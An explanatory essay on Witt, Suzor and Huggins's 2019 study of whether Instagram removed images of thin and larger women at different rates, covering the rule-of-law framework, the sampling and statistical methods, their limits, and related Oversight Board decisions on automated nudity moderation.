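# "The Rule of Law on Instagram": Witt, Suzor and Huggins on the moderation of images of women's bodies

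## The complaints about Instagram and the rule-of-law standard

Witt, Suzor and Huggins (2019), in *The Rule of Law on Instagram*, asked whether Instagram treated similar pictures of women's bodies alike. They sorted 4,944 images by the woman's apparent body type and found that those labelled Underweight disappeared most often and those labelled Overweight least often. They could not tell from the data whether Instagram or the user had taken a picture down.

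The study appeared in the UNSW Law Journal, and all three authors worked at the Queensland University of Technology in Brisbane. Alice Witt was writing a doctorate in the university's Digital Media Research Centre. Nicolas Suzor, an associate professor, had written since at least 2010 on how companies govern the people who use their services. With Van Geelen and West, he had just reviewed the research in this field in *Evaluating the Legitimacy of Platform Governance* (2018), aiming to let scholars rank internet companies against human rights and principles of legitimate governance. Anna Huggins was a senior lecturer in law, and Suzor had already drawn on her work for the idea that the rule of law can be used to test whether governance is legitimate.

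### The dispute over removed pictures

From about 2014, news outlets ran stories about women whose pictures had disappeared from Instagram. The pictures showed stretch marks, cellulite or plus-size women in bikinis, and the women who posted them thought they were harmless. One plus-size blogger wrote in 2016 that Instagram had removed her bikini post and that she still did not know why. Some outlets accused the company of "fat-phobia", and others suggested that it was less likely to remove pictures of thin women, such as the slim, toned bodies common under #fitspiration.

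Witt and colleagues also cite contrary news stories, which reported that Instagram had taken down revealing pictures of women who fitted the thin ideal. Some users credited the platform with making room for bodies that mainstream media ignored. By May 2019, users had published around 3.8 million posts under #effyourbeautystandards, a hashtag that the model Tess Holliday founded to encourage women to accept their bodies.

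These stories could not settle the matter, because each concerned one woman or a handful of pictures, and newspapers have little reason to report on pictures that stay up. In the complaints on both sides, users did not know which rule they had broken or why somebody else's similar picture had stayed up. Instagram's notice to users read "We have removed your image because it doesn't follow our Community Guidelines", but did not identify the guideline.

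### How Instagram moderated pictures in 2018 and 2019

Content moderation means setting and enforcing a platform's rules on what users may post. Instagram's public rules were short. Its Terms of Use allowed the company to remove anything it believed violated its policies. Its Community Guidelines prohibited nudity, including "some photos of female nipples" and close-ups of fully nude buttocks, but allowed pictures of women breastfeeding and of mastectomy scars. The guidelines did not define "nudity". Witt and colleagues say that such a word has a wide "penumbra of uncertainty", a phrase they borrow from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, meaning that the word clearly applies in some cases but that many others are doubtful. A picture of a woman in a small bikini, or with her hands over her breasts, could easily be a doubtful case.

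Users uploaded around 95 million photos and videos to Instagram a day. Large platforms did most of their review after publication, usually because another user had complained. On Instagram, a user who objected to a post could report it as spam or as inappropriate and choose a reason from a short menu. A reviewer would then typically leave the post up, take it down or pass it to a specialist policy team. Instagram maintained that the number of reports against a post did not affect the outcome. But reports still influenced which posts were reviewed, and Instagram could not check why a user had made one. Some people reported posts as a prank or as part of an organised campaign to silence somebody.

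About 15,000 people, most of them working for outside firms, reviewed posts for Facebook and Instagram. Each reportedly handled hundreds of posts a day, and sometimes thousands, so many decisions took seconds. Reviewers followed detailed internal instructions that differed from the public guidelines, and many had signed agreements not to discuss those instructions. Suzor (2016), in *Digital constitutionalism*, describes a Facebook manual, leaked in 2012, that prohibited female nipples but not male ones and permitted pictures of crushed heads as long as "no insides are showing". No user could have worked out such rules from a general request to post appropriate content. Facebook published a version of its internal guidelines in April 2018, but Witt and colleagues point out that Instagram offered nothing as detailed.

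Platforms were also increasingly using software to fight spam and to match uploads against databases of known objectionable material, but nobody outside the company knew how much it influenced decisions about a picture of a woman in underwear. Much of the available information about the human reviewers came from journalism about Facebook. The two services shared a parent company and reviewers, so the general account probably holds for Instagram, though the details may not.

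American law put little pressure on Instagram to explain its moderation. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. It also lets platforms moderate without meeting any particular standard.

### Why a company should answer to the rule of law

The rule of law is the ideal that power should operate under known, general rules and not arbitrarily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law*, its basic requirement is that people in positions of authority act within a framework of well-established public norms. Lawyers normally apply the term to governments, so an obvious objection to the whole study is that Instagram is a private business. Its users make a consumer contract with it, accepting its terms in return for access. In the United States, where most of the large platforms are based, constitutional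 rights bind the state and almost never apply between private parties. On this view, a user who dislikes how Instagram treats her pictures can simply leave.

Witt and colleagues answer with an argument from Martin Krygier, a legal theorist at the University of New South Wales. Krygier (2015), in *Four Puzzles about the Rule of Law*, complains that most writers begin by listing the institutions or features that make up the rule of law, when they should begin by asking what it is for. His example is judicial independence, which appears on most such lists. After the fall of communism, several countries quickly gave their judges self-government and protection from outside interference, which made it impossible to remove incompetent and corrupt judges from the old system. These countries gained judicial independence without the benefits it was supposed to bring.

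For Krygier, the purpose of the rule of law is to reduce the possibility that people with significant power will use it arbitrarily. He takes his definition of "arbitrary" from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who calls a choice arbitrary when the person making it can do as they please, without considering the interests or opinions of those it affects. Krygier explicitly includes social and economic power as well as political power, so the concern applies to companies as well as governments. Witt and colleagues conclude that if arbitrariness is the problem, it should not matter whether the source of the power is public or private.

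Suzor uses the term "digital constitutionalism" for rethinking how to limit power in the digital age, including the power of private companies. In his 2016 draft, he examined the terms of service of fifteen large social media platforms, including Instagram. He argues that such terms function as a constitution because they establish who may make and enforce the rules, but do so badly because they grant power and hardly limit it. Most of the fifteen allowed the platform to close an account at any time, and many of those allowed it to do so for any reason or none. Facebook and Instagram used somewhat milder wording, nearly identical on the two platforms, but Suzor judged that it still left the company in almost complete control.

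The contract argument also assumes that users really agreed to the terms, which Suzor doubts. Users do not negotiate the terms and mostly do not read them, and a person who leaves an established network may lose touch with the people on it. From 2009 Facebook let users vote on changes to its terms, but the result would bind the company only if more than 30 per cent of active users took part. In 2012, 668,872 people voted, less than 1 per cent of registered users, and 88 per cent of the voters opposed the changes. Facebook made the changes anyway and ended binding votes.

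Witt and colleagues concede that it "would not be ideal" for lawmakers to hold platforms like Instagram to the standards of constitutional governments, because this would burden the company, its users and the wider market. Suzor goes further in *Lawless*, his book on the same theme, writing that it would be "disastrous" to apply those standards directly to private platforms. Governments control armies and police, collect taxes and imprison people, he argues, so society accepts a heavy bureaucracy to keep them in check.

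That concession leaves it unclear how much of the standard a platform should have to meet. Digital constitutionalism has also since attracted criticism. *Against digital constitutionalism* argues that its supporters misdescribe the line between public and private, and that the rise of digital companies is part of a longer history of transnational corporations gaining power. *Reimagining digital constitutionalism* defends the idea against the charge that it is camouflage for companies' private policies, but presents it as a discourse meant to exhort. The Instagram study is easiest to read as exhortation, because it measures the company against an ideal and does not accuse it of breaking any law.

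### The six values

To make the ideal usable, Witt and colleagues break it down into formal equality, certainty, reason giving, transparency, participation and accountability. This approach is slightly at odds with Krygier's warning about lists. Witt and colleagues accept that no universal set of rule-of-law values exists. They chose these six because they are well established in the Anglo-American constitutional tradition and match users' complaints. Meaningful consent and substantive human rights, which were both in Suzor's 2016 list, do not appear as separate values.

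Witt, Suzor and Huggins use the image data to test only formal equality and the closely related question of whether a picture's removal was predictable. They judge the other values from Instagram's published rules and its statements to users and the public, so those judgements would stand even if the count of removed pictures had been different.

Certainty requires rules that are open, so that users can find everything that applies to their posts, and clear, so that few cases are doubtful. For Instagram this would mean less ambiguous wording, examples of what it allows and prohibits, and access to reviewers' guidelines. Witt and colleagues find certainty lacking because the public rules left key terms undefined and the rules that reviewers applied were confidential.

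Reason giving would require Instagram to tell each user why it removed their post. A standard notice that mentions the guidelines as a whole does not meet this requirement, since the user cannot tell what to change next time or whether the reviewer made a mistake. Witt, Suzor and Huggins add that when companies give no reasons, users come up with their own explanations, commonly that the company is biased.

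On transparency, Witt, Suzor and Huggins look for moderation processes that are as open as possible, and for regular reports on how much content the platform removes, who removes it, why and how. Instagram did not publish the volume or nature of the posts that users flagged or that it took down. Witt and colleagues also acknowledge that disclosure has limits, because a report's value depends on the information in it and a company can publish a great deal without changing anything.

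Participation means that users can express their views on the rules and on decisions that affect them, and can engage with the people who make those decisions. Instagram's users could report one another's posts through a fixed menu, but they had no part in the internal discussions in which the company decided what counted as appropriate. The company could still use the report button to present its decisions as reflecting the community's wishes.

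Accountability requires more than supplying information. Witt and colleagues adopt a definition from the regulation scholar Julia Black, under which one party gives an account of its conduct and another has the power to impose consequences. Users would need some way to challenge a removal and obtain redress, and outside bodies such as regulators and civil society groups would need some power over the company. The contract made it hard for users to bring such challenges. None of the fifteen sets of terms that Suzor examined in 2016 established a formal internal dispute procedure, and all of them limited the platform's liability. International human rights law offers outside bodies limited help because it places its main duties on states. Witt and colleagues describe both transparency and accountability as limited, a slightly milder verdict than they give on the other values.

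Formal equality means treating like cases alike, whatever the wider social outcome. On Instagram, it would mean that similar pictures that did not appear to break a published rule had a similar chance of staying up, whatever the size of the woman in them. Witt, Suzor and Huggins found that removal rates differed by body type and concluded that formal equality was lacking. This is their least secure conclusion, because the difference in rates counts against Instagram only to the extent that Instagram removed the pictures. They say there is less cause for concern where users took down their own.

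Feminist scholars have criticised formal equality because the Anglo-American tradition uses the white man as the standard for how everyone else should be treated. They also argue that simply comparing treatment cannot capture the more complex harms people experience when a platform removes their posts. The usual alternative is substantive equality, which focuses on results and may require unequal treatment to reach them, for example by giving more prominence to minority voices.

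Formal and substantive equality can lead to opposite judgments of the same conduct. Suppose Instagram had told its reviewers to be especially careful with pictures of larger women, in response to criticism that it promoted a thin ideal. Witt and colleagues mention such a policy as one possible explanation for their results. It would fail a test of formal equality, but a supporter of substantive equality might approve of it. Witt and colleagues accept that the criticisms of formal equality have force, and they leave substantive equality to later research. They start with the formal test because their study was exploratory, and they wanted to find out whether users' claims of unequal treatment had any support before asking the harder question of what fair treatment of women on Instagram would involve.

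## How the images were collected, coded and counted

Witt and colleagues used a black-box method to find out whether similar pictures had a similar chance of staying on Instagram. In this method, researchers who cannot see inside a system record what goes in and what comes out, and look for patterns linking the two. Here the inputs were pictures, and the only output was whether each picture was still available about a month later. The researchers hypothesised that pictures of Underweight and Overweight women disappeared at different rates, but did not predict which rate would be higher.

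### Collecting the pictures

Computer programs at the Queensland University of Technology collected pictures from 14 hashtags, the searchable labels that users add to their posts. Five described body size (#thin, #skinny, #curvy, #thick and #fatgirl) and two described fitness (#fitgirl and #fitboy). The other seven were #girl, #lgbt, #lesbian, #stretchmarks, #postpartum, #breastfeeding and #effyourbeautystandards. Witt and colleagues chose some of these, such as #curvy, because news stories about women's bodies on Instagram had mentioned them. They chose #postpartum and #stretchmarks because users had complained about the removal of such pictures. They also included some very popular hashtags to broaden the sample, such as #girl, which had more than 350 million posts. *A New Black Box Methodology* (Witt, 2019), a conference paper on the same study, lists 12 of the hashtags, leaving out #breastfeeding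 and #fitboy.

Users often add popular hashtags to reach a larger audience, whether or not the hashtags describe the picture. A picture under #skinny might show a large woman, or no woman at all, so the researchers could not rely on hashtags to sort pictures by body type.

Every six hours the programs took the latest 20 images from each hashtag, or up to 80 a day per hashtag and 1,120 across all 14. About a month after collecting an image, they tested whether it was still available. The full collection contained 120,866 images, of which 23,943 (19.8 per cent) were no longer available and 96,923 remained.

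The programs could collect only pictures that were public when they ran, so the data exclude any that Instagram blocked during upload or took down before the next collection. A picture counts as not removed if it disappeared after the second check, or if Instagram took it down and restored it between the two checks. Instagram sometimes restored pictures and apologised after a public complaint, so the data may miss some of the mistakes that users complained about.

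The collection also excluded private accounts and pictures without any of the chosen hashtags, so Witt and colleagues say that their results cannot be generalised to all images of women's bodies on Instagram. Collecting more was difficult because, as Witt notes, Instagram was restricting its official interface for outside software, and it was unclear whether scraping, the automated copying of data from web pages, was legal.

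### Choosing which pictures to code

A person had to judge the woman's body type in each picture, so the researchers drew a smaller sample of 9,582 images, of which 4,759 had been removed and 4,823 remained. They chose nearly equal numbers because a simple random sample of the same size would have contained only about 1,900 removed images, and they wanted more of them to analyse. Case-control studies in medicine similarly select people with and without a disease separately, because a random sample might contain too few patients. The share of removed images in such a sample reflects the researchers' choice, so they have to correct for it before they can estimate a removal rate.

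The researchers then narrowed the 9,582 images to 4,944 that showed women's bodies. They left out close-ups of faces, pictures of two or more women with different body types, and anything that Instagram's Terms of Use or Community Guidelines explicitly prohibited, such as pornography. Most of the remaining images were selfies and portraits showing a large part of the body. Witt and colleagues do not report how many images they excluded for each reason.

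Leaving out prohibited pictures narrowed the question. A moderation system can do four things:

- remove a prohibited picture (a true positive)
- leave up a prohibited picture (a false negative)
- leave up a permitted picture (a true negative)
- remove a permitted picture (a false positive).

Witt and colleagues had excluded the prohibited pictures, so they treated every coded image that stayed up as a true negative and every one that disappeared as a potential false positive. They argue that Instagram should have moderated these images alike because none visibly broke its rules. This argument depends on their own reading of Instagram's public rules, which did not define nudity. Some pictures they judged acceptable may have broken the more detailed rules that Instagram's reviewers followed.

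### Sorting the women by body type

The researchers coded the images using the Photographic Figure Rating Scale, which Viren Swami and colleagues published in 2008 and psychologists use to study body image. The scale consists of ten photographs of women, arranged by body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) and numbered from thinnest to largest. *Are explicit and implicit affective attitudes toward different body shape categories related*, a study of young women that also used the scale, describes the photographs as showing real women in the same clothing and posture, without their faces.

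The scale has five categories with two photographs in each. Witt and colleagues reduced these to three because news stories mostly described women as either "skinny" or "curvy". They used the middle label for women who did not clearly belong at either end. A comparison with the BMI ranges listed by Barcin Güzeldere, Gençtürk and colleagues (2026) in *Relationship between nutrition knowledge level, body perception and emotional eating* shows that their cut-offs do not follow the scale's own categories.

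| Photograph | BMI range (rounded) | Scale's own category | Label in the Instagram study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | up to 15.7 | Emaciated | Underweight |
| 3–4 | 15.7 to 19.4 | Underweight | Underweight |
| 5 | 19.4 to 21.7 | Average | Underweight |
| 6 | 21.7 to 25.0 | Average | Mid-Range |
| 7 | 25.0 to 28.1 | Overweight | Mid-Range |
| 8 | 28.1 to 32.6 | Overweight | Overweight |
| 9–10 | 32.6 and above | Obese | Overweight |

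The study's Underweight label therefore includes many women whose weight is medically normal. A woman who is 165 cm tall and weighs 55 kg would resemble photograph 5, but her BMI is about 20, above the usual underweight threshold of 18.5. "Slim" would describe this group more accurately.

Witt and colleagues labelled 3,879 images Underweight, 524 Mid-Range and 541 Overweight. Almost four in five were Underweight, even though several of the hashtags referred to larger bodies. They suggest that this reflects the popularity of the thin and toned ideal. They deny that their cut-offs caused the imbalance, pointing out that fewer than 20 images matched photographs 1 and 2. This does not rule out the cut-offs as a cause, because the doubtful boundary is at photograph 5, and they do not report how many images matched it.

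### Checking the coding

Witt coded the images, and a volunteer independently coded some of them to see whether another person would choose the same labels. The researchers calculated that they needed 199 images for this check and used 410: 190 Underweight, 138 Mid-Range and 82 Overweight. About a third of these images were Mid-Range, compared with about a tenth of the full coded set. This probably made the check harder to pass, since the middle label was the most subjective of the three.

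They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. Two people who label pictures at random will sometimes agree by luck, and kappa allows for this. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, gives the formula as:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders' kappa was 0.83, on a scale where 0 means that they agreed no more often than chance would predict and 1 means that they always agreed. Witt and colleagues call this excellent, though it would count as strong under the stricter standards McHugh proposes for health research.

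The article does not give the percentage of images on which the coders agreed, but it can be estimated from kappa. If both coders used the three labels in the proportions above, they would have agreed by chance on about 37 per cent of the images. A kappa of 0.83 then corresponds to agreement on about 89 per cent, so they would have disagreed on roughly 45 of the 410 images.

This is good evidence that two people could apply the scheme in much the same way. It does not show whether they judged the women's bodies correctly, because both worked from photographs and could have made the same mistakes. Random errors would tend to make the groups look more alike and so hide part of any difference in removal. Errors would be more serious if the coder knew which images had disappeared. Witt and colleagues say the software classified images as removed or not removed after the manual coding, which reduces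 that risk.

### From the sample to removal rates

In the coded sample, 2,169 of the 3,879 Underweight images had gone, or 55.9 per cent. This is far too high as an estimate for the whole collection, because the researchers had deliberately filled half the sample with removed images. They corrected it by giving each image a weight equal to the number of images it represented in the full collection:

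- removed images: 23,943 / 4,759 = about 5.031
- remaining images: 96,923 / 4,823 = about 20.095

For the Underweight group, the 2,169 removed images represent about 10,910 in the full collection (2,169 × 5.031). The 1,710 remaining images represent about 34,360 (1,710 × 20.095). The estimated removal rate is therefore 10,910 out of 45,270, or 24.1 per cent. The same calculation gives 16.9 per cent for Mid-Range and 11.4 per cent for Overweight.

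| | Removed | Remaining | Removal rate in sample | Weighted removal rate | Odds ratio against Overweight (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight | 2,169 | 1,710 | 55.9% | 24.1% | 2.48 (2.05 to 3.00) |
| Mid-Range | 235 | 289 | 44.8% | 16.9% | 1.59 (1.24 to 2.04) |
| Overweight | 183 | 358 | 33.8% | 11.4% | 1 (comparison group) |
| All coded images | 2,587 | 2,357 | 52.3% | 22% | – |

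The weighting assumes that the 9,582 sampled images were typical of the removed and remaining images in the full collection. It corrects only for the sample's half-and-half split and cannot make the 14 hashtags representative of Instagram.

### Testing the difference

Witt and colleagues first used a chi-square test, which compares the actual counts with the counts expected if body type and removal were unrelated. Of the coded images, 52.3 per cent were no longer online. If body type made no difference, about 283 of the 541 Overweight images would have been missing, but only 183 were. The test combines all such gaps into a single number, here 106.016. If body type and removal were unrelated, a value this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

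About 70 per cent of the chi-square value comes from the Overweight group, because an unusually large share of its images had stayed up. Underweight images made up most of the sample, so their removal rate was bound to be close to the average.

A large sample can make a slight difference statistically significant, so Witt, Suzor and Huggins also report phi, which measures the strength of the association. Dividing the chi-square value by the number of images and taking the square root gives a phi of 0.146. Zero would mean no association and 1 a perfect one, and by the usual rule of thumb 0.146 is small. Body type would have been a poor guide to whether a particular image disappeared, since about three-quarters of the Underweight images stayed up.

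The test also treats every image as an independent observation. If one user posted 30 pictures and then closed the account, all 30 would disappear because of a single decision. Witt and colleagues do not report how many accounts the images came from, so the evidence may be somewhat weaker than a sample of 4,944 suggests.

### The odds ratios

To compare the groups directly, Witt and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Body type was the only factor in their model, so anyone can reproduce the results from the counts. The odds of removal are the number of removed images divided by the number that remained:

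- Underweight: 2,169 / 1,710 = 1.268
- Overweight: 183 / 358 = 0.511
- odds ratio: 1.268 / 0.511 = 2.48

The odds of removal were thus 2.48 times as high for Underweight images as for Overweight ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which indicates how far off the estimate might be because of random sampling, runs from 2.05 to 3.00. For Mid-Range images the ratio was 1.59, with an interval from 1.24 to 2.04. Neither interval includes 1, which would mean equal odds.

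These figures come from the unweighted sample, but weighting would not change them. It multiplies every removed count by 5.031 and every remaining count by 20.095, so the odds in each group shrink by the same factor, to about a quarter. Dividing the Underweight odds by the Overweight odds cancels that factor out.

Weighting changes the ratio of removal rates from about 1.7 (55.9 / 33.8) to about 2.1 (24.1 / 11.4). Ning, Lam and Reilly (2022) explain in *Estimating risk ratio from any standard epidemiological design by doubling the cases* that selecting people by outcome in medical research likewise distorts the ratio of risks but not the odds ratio. Researchers can recover the ratio of risks by weighting if they know what fraction of each group they sampled.

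An Underweight image was therefore about 2.1 times as likely to disappear as an Overweight one, not 2.48 times. Ning and colleagues warn that people often mistake odds ratios for risk ratios and so exaggerate an effect. The two measures are close when an outcome is rare, but here nearly a quarter of the Underweight images had disappeared.

### What "up to 22 per cent" means

Witt and colleagues write in their introduction that "up to 22 per cent of images that were removed" did not breach Instagram's policies. This figure is easy to misread because, taken literally, it means that about one removal in five was a possible mistake and the other four were justified.

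After weighting, the 4,944 coded images represent 60,381 images in the full collection, of which 13,015 had disappeared. That is 21.6 per cent, which Witt, Suzor and Huggins round to 22. The figure is therefore the share of all coded images that disappeared, not the share of removals that were mistaken. The coders had already excluded visibly prohibited pictures, so by the study's definition all 13,015 removals were potential false positives.

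The wording is better in the article's abstract, which says that up to 22 per cent of images are potentially false positives, and in a footnote, which calls the figure a "maximal false positive rate". The footnote's term is correct because a false positive rate is the share of permitted items that a system wrongly removes. Witt's conference paper also describes the 22 per cent as a share of the images in the coded sample, although the unweighted share in that sample was 52.3 per cent.

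The mistaken version has spread anyway. Fstoppers' *Understanding Instagram's Oversight Board Decision to Allow Nipples* is about a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Instagram's parent company, Meta. According to the article, the ruling cited a study in which 22 per cent of the images of women's bodies removed from Instagram were false positives.

The true rate of wrongful removal could be anywhere from zero to 22 per cent. The 22 per cent includes pictures that users took down themselves, and Instagram may have removed others for valid reasons that a coder could not see, such as a copyright complaint.

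The 22 per cent rate is close to that of the whole collection, where 19.8 per cent of images disappeared. Subtracting the weighted coded images from the full collection leaves about 60,500 images of the kinds the coders excluded, of which about 18 per cent disappeared. Images of women's bodies therefore disappeared slightly more often than the rest, but this gap was much smaller than the one between images of Underweight and Overweight women.

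### The result and the original complaint

Images of thin women were removed at a higher rate, contrary to the complaint that Instagram spared them. Witt and colleagues found this "somewhat surprising" and concluded that claims of leniency "could be overstated".

Their caution is reasonable, because the complaints were about Instagram's decisions and the removal rates also include images that users deleted themselves. The averages cannot show whether Instagram treated any particular woman fairly. About one in nine Overweight images disappeared within the month, and some of those may have been the kind of mistaken removal that plus-size users had described.

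## Whether users, reviewers or software removed the images

Instagram did not explain why a picture was no longer available, so Witt and colleagues could not tell which pictures the company had removed and which users had deleted. When a video was missing from YouTube at the time, YouTube showed a notice telling visitors whether the user or YouTube had removed it, and sometimes which policy it had broken. Witt, Suzor and Huggins write that with similar notices from Instagram, they could have given a more definitive answer to users' claims of bias.

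Users take down their own pictures for many reasons, such as wanting a tidier profile or a different public image, receiving hostile comments, or worrying about their privacy. Instagram also lets users archive a post, which hides it from everyone else without deleting it. The researchers' software counted all of these pictures as removed.

### How deletion by users could change the result

The study's estimated removal rates were 24.1 per cent for Underweight images and 11.4 per cent for Overweight ones. The table below gives three invented examples of how those rates could be divided between removals by Instagram and removals by users.

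| Invented case | Instagram removed (Underweight / Overweight) | Users deleted (Underweight / Overweight) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram treats both groups alike | 1% / 1% | 23.1% / 10.4% |
| Instagram is stricter with thin women | 14.1% / 1.4% | 10% / 10% |
| Instagram is stricter with larger women | 2% / 4% | 22.1% / 7.4% |

The study's figures therefore fit a company with no bias, one that removes pictures of thin women ten times as often as pictures of larger women, and one that removes pictures of larger women twice as often as pictures of thin women. A larger sample would not have helped, because the statistical tests account only for chance, not for who took the pictures down.

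Users probably often deleted their own images, since many of the images that the coders left out also disappeared, although some of those broke Instagram's rules. If Instagram removed the same small share of both groups, users must have deleted Underweight images at roughly twice the rate of Overweight ones. Witt and colleagues think that communities on Instagram may have had different deletion habits, but they had no data on this. They suggest interviewing users or gaining access to Instagram's internal records.

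### What could have led Instagram to remove more pictures of thin women

If Instagram did remove many of the pictures, its reviewers may have been following their confidential instructions. Witt and colleagues raise the possibility that these instructions called for extra care with pictures of larger women. A rule about underwear or poses could also have affected one group more than the other without mentioning body size.

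Reviewers may also have made mistakes or followed their own values, especially under time pressure. Random mistakes would have affected the groups about equally. Reviewers could have produced a gap only if they shared a bias or saw more pictures from one group.

Users may have reported pictures of thin women more often. Witt and colleagues suggest that these pictures were more visible and so attracted more complaints, while users posted body-positive pictures to smaller and less acrimonious groups. Suppose reviewers remove one in ten of the pictures reported to them, whatever the woman's size. If users report 20 per cent of Underweight images and 10 per cent of Overweight ones, Instagram will remove 2 per cent and 1 per cent respectively. The reviewers have treated both groups alike, but a picture of a thin woman is twice as likely to be removed. Whether this breaches formal equality depends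 on whether the test applies only to the reviewers' decisions or to the whole system, including the reports.

Instagram could check this explanation by comparing only pictures that users had reported. If the gap disappeared, the reports would be the likely cause. If it remained, the reviewers or their instructions would need examining. Some removals may have had nothing to do with the woman's body, because copyright owners, governments and people with personal grievances also ask platforms to take posts down.

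### Factors missing from the analysis

The regression included only body type, so it did not adjust for other differences between the groups, such as hashtag, pose, amount of skin shown or kind of account.

Differences between hashtags alone could produce a gap in removal rates. In a hypothetical case, 30 per cent of all pictures under one hashtag disappear and 10 per cent under another, regardless of body type. If 70 per cent of the Underweight images and 7 per cent of the Overweight ones come from the first hashtag, and the rest from the second, the removal rates will be 24 per cent and 11.4 per cent, almost exactly those in the study. Witt and colleagues do not report removal rates for each hashtag, so readers cannot check how much of the gap arose in this way.

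The amount of skin shown could matter because the coders left out only pictures that Instagram explicitly prohibited, so the rest could include both a clothed selfie and a woman in a very small bikini. If the Underweight group contained more revealing pictures, reviewers would have found more doubtful cases in it, and the gap would partly reflect the nudity rule. Pose could have a similar effect, since a reviewer might regard the same bikini as sexual in one picture and ordinary in another.

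Witt, Suzor and Huggins acknowledge that they did not examine race, age, disability or religion. Race could have affected the comparison if the groups differed in racial make-up and Instagram treated women of different races differently. A group's average removal rate, such as 24.1 per cent, could also hide much higher rates for some women in the group than for others.

Instagram may also have removed some images because of the type of account that posted them. If it closed many spam accounts, and these mostly used pictures of slim women, the closures would have raised the removal rate of Underweight images for reasons unrelated to nudity or body size.

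Researchers could code some of these features and add them to the regression, but they would need more pictures of larger women. The 541 Overweight images average fewer than 40 per hashtag, which leaves few to compare once researchers also account for pose and clothing.

### Applying the method to automated moderation

Witt and colleagues did not measure automated moderation. They describe the influence of algorithms as "presently unknown", so software may have removed many of the coded images or none.

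The paper's basic method of comparing what happens to similar pictures still suits a classifier, which is software trained to sort content into categories such as nudity or no nudity. A tester with access to the classifier can give it two sets of permitted pictures that differ mainly in the woman's body type and compare how often it flags each set. Users cannot delete pictures during such a test, so the tester does not have to work out who removed them. The tester must still match the two sets for clothing, pose and other features.

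*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) reports a test of how often three classifiers wrongly labelled artistic nudes as unsafe. Two of the three made this mistake significantly more often with artworks showing women than with those showing men. There were 81 artworks that all three wrongly flagged, more than half of them from 1900 to 1950. The test gives no direct evidence about photographs of thin and larger women, but it shows that researchers can measure unequal error rates when they control which images the software receives.

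Outsiders studying Instagram do not have that control, and they miss pictures that disappear before their programs can collect them. Missing these pictures matters more as moderation gets faster. If a classifier made most of its mistakes within minutes, a study like this one would mainly count later removals by reviewers and users, and the classifier could look much fairer than it was.

### Pictures that stay up but reach fewer people

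The study also could not detect pictures that Instagram left up but showed to fewer people. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend?*, calls this practice "reduction" and argues that it is a form of content moderation. Platforms use classifiers to find posts that come close to breaking a rule, then rank them lower in feeds or leave them out of recommendations. Anyone who goes directly to these posts can still see them.

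Facebook and Instagram announced a policy of this kind in May 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the parent company, later argued that the closer a post comes to breaking the rules, the more people engage with it, wherever the company draws the line. On this argument, stricter rules would only move the problem, while showing such posts to fewer people would remove the reward for making them. Gillespie doubts this theory of people's tastes and notes that the theory lets the company act responsibly without admitting responsibility.

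In July 2021 Instagram gave users a setting for "sensitive" recommendations, with the options "allow", "limit" and "limit even more". "Limit" was the default, so Instagram left some posts out of recommendations even for users who had not asked it to. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said the setting focused on content that was sexually suggestive or related to firearms or drugs.

A permitted picture of a woman in a bikini could easily fall into the sexually suggestive category. Witt and colleagues would have counted it as correctly moderated as long as it stayed online. Reducing the reach of one group's pictures could even lower that group's removal rate, because fewer people would see and report them. The low removal rate for Overweight images is therefore compatible with Instagram either protecting those pictures or hiding them, and the study's data cannot distinguish between the two.

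### Oversight Board cases in which the cause is known

The Oversight Board can ask Meta how it came to remove a post, so its decisions contain information that Witt and colleagues lacked. But the decisions describe individual cases, so they cannot show how often such removals happen.

In January 2021, the Oversight Board decided *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a case about a picture that a user in Brazil had posted to Instagram in October 2020 to raise awareness of breast cancer. The picture contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them showing uncovered female nipples. A nudity classifier found and removed the post, although Facebook (now Meta) allowed nipples in pictures about breast cancer awareness. The software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top of the picture. Facebook noticed the mistake only after the Board took the case, and restored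 the post in December, after the October campaign had ended.

Facebook asked the Oversight Board to consider only the outcome, and argued that it did not matter whether a person or software had removed the post. The Board disagreed. It accepted that platforms need software to detect possible violations, but found that relying on software alone leads to the removal of too many permitted posts, because software has a limited ability to assess context. The Board also reasoned that an inaccurate classifier will probably affect women more, because the rules restrict female nipples and not male ones. It inferred this from the wording of the rule and did not compare error rates for women and men.

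The Board recommended that Facebook tell users when software had removed their posts and let them appeal to a person. It also asked the company to audit a representative sample of automated removals and to publish how many posts software removed under each rule and how many of those removals reviewers later reversed. Such figures would help answer the question that Witt and colleagues could not, particularly if the audit also recorded body type.

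Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that in July 2021 the company improved Instagram's detection of text about breast cancer. Between 25 February and 27 March 2023, this helped send an additional 2,500 posts, about 80 a day, to human reviewers. The system would previously have removed these posts. The figure does not show how many the reviewers left up.

Human review does not help when the rule is the problem. The Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) covered four posts, including an Instagram picture of two bare-chested women in the traditional dress of the Himba people of Namibia. A classifier removed it in July 2024, the user appealed, and a human reviewer confirmed the removal. The picture broke the written rule against visible female nipples. Meta sometimes made exceptions for Indigenous nudity, but only its specialist teams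 could grant them, and ordinary reviewers had no instructions to pass such posts on to those teams.

The Oversight Board ordered Meta to restore the picture. It found that a complete ban, with only occasional exceptions, disproportionately restricted Indigenous women's self-expression and other people's access to information about their culture. Meta replied that its enforcement technology made new exceptions difficult. The Board pointed out that the company already had to recognise other permitted kinds of nudity, such as nudity in protests, and recommended a public exception that specialist teams would apply.

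Another post in the same decision, a video of Himba people dancing, gives some support to the idea that visibility affects removal. A classifier flagged the video for human review, but it was not a priority and nobody reviewed it. The classifier flagged it again after its views or interactions increased, and a reviewer then removed it, so a less popular copy might have stayed up.

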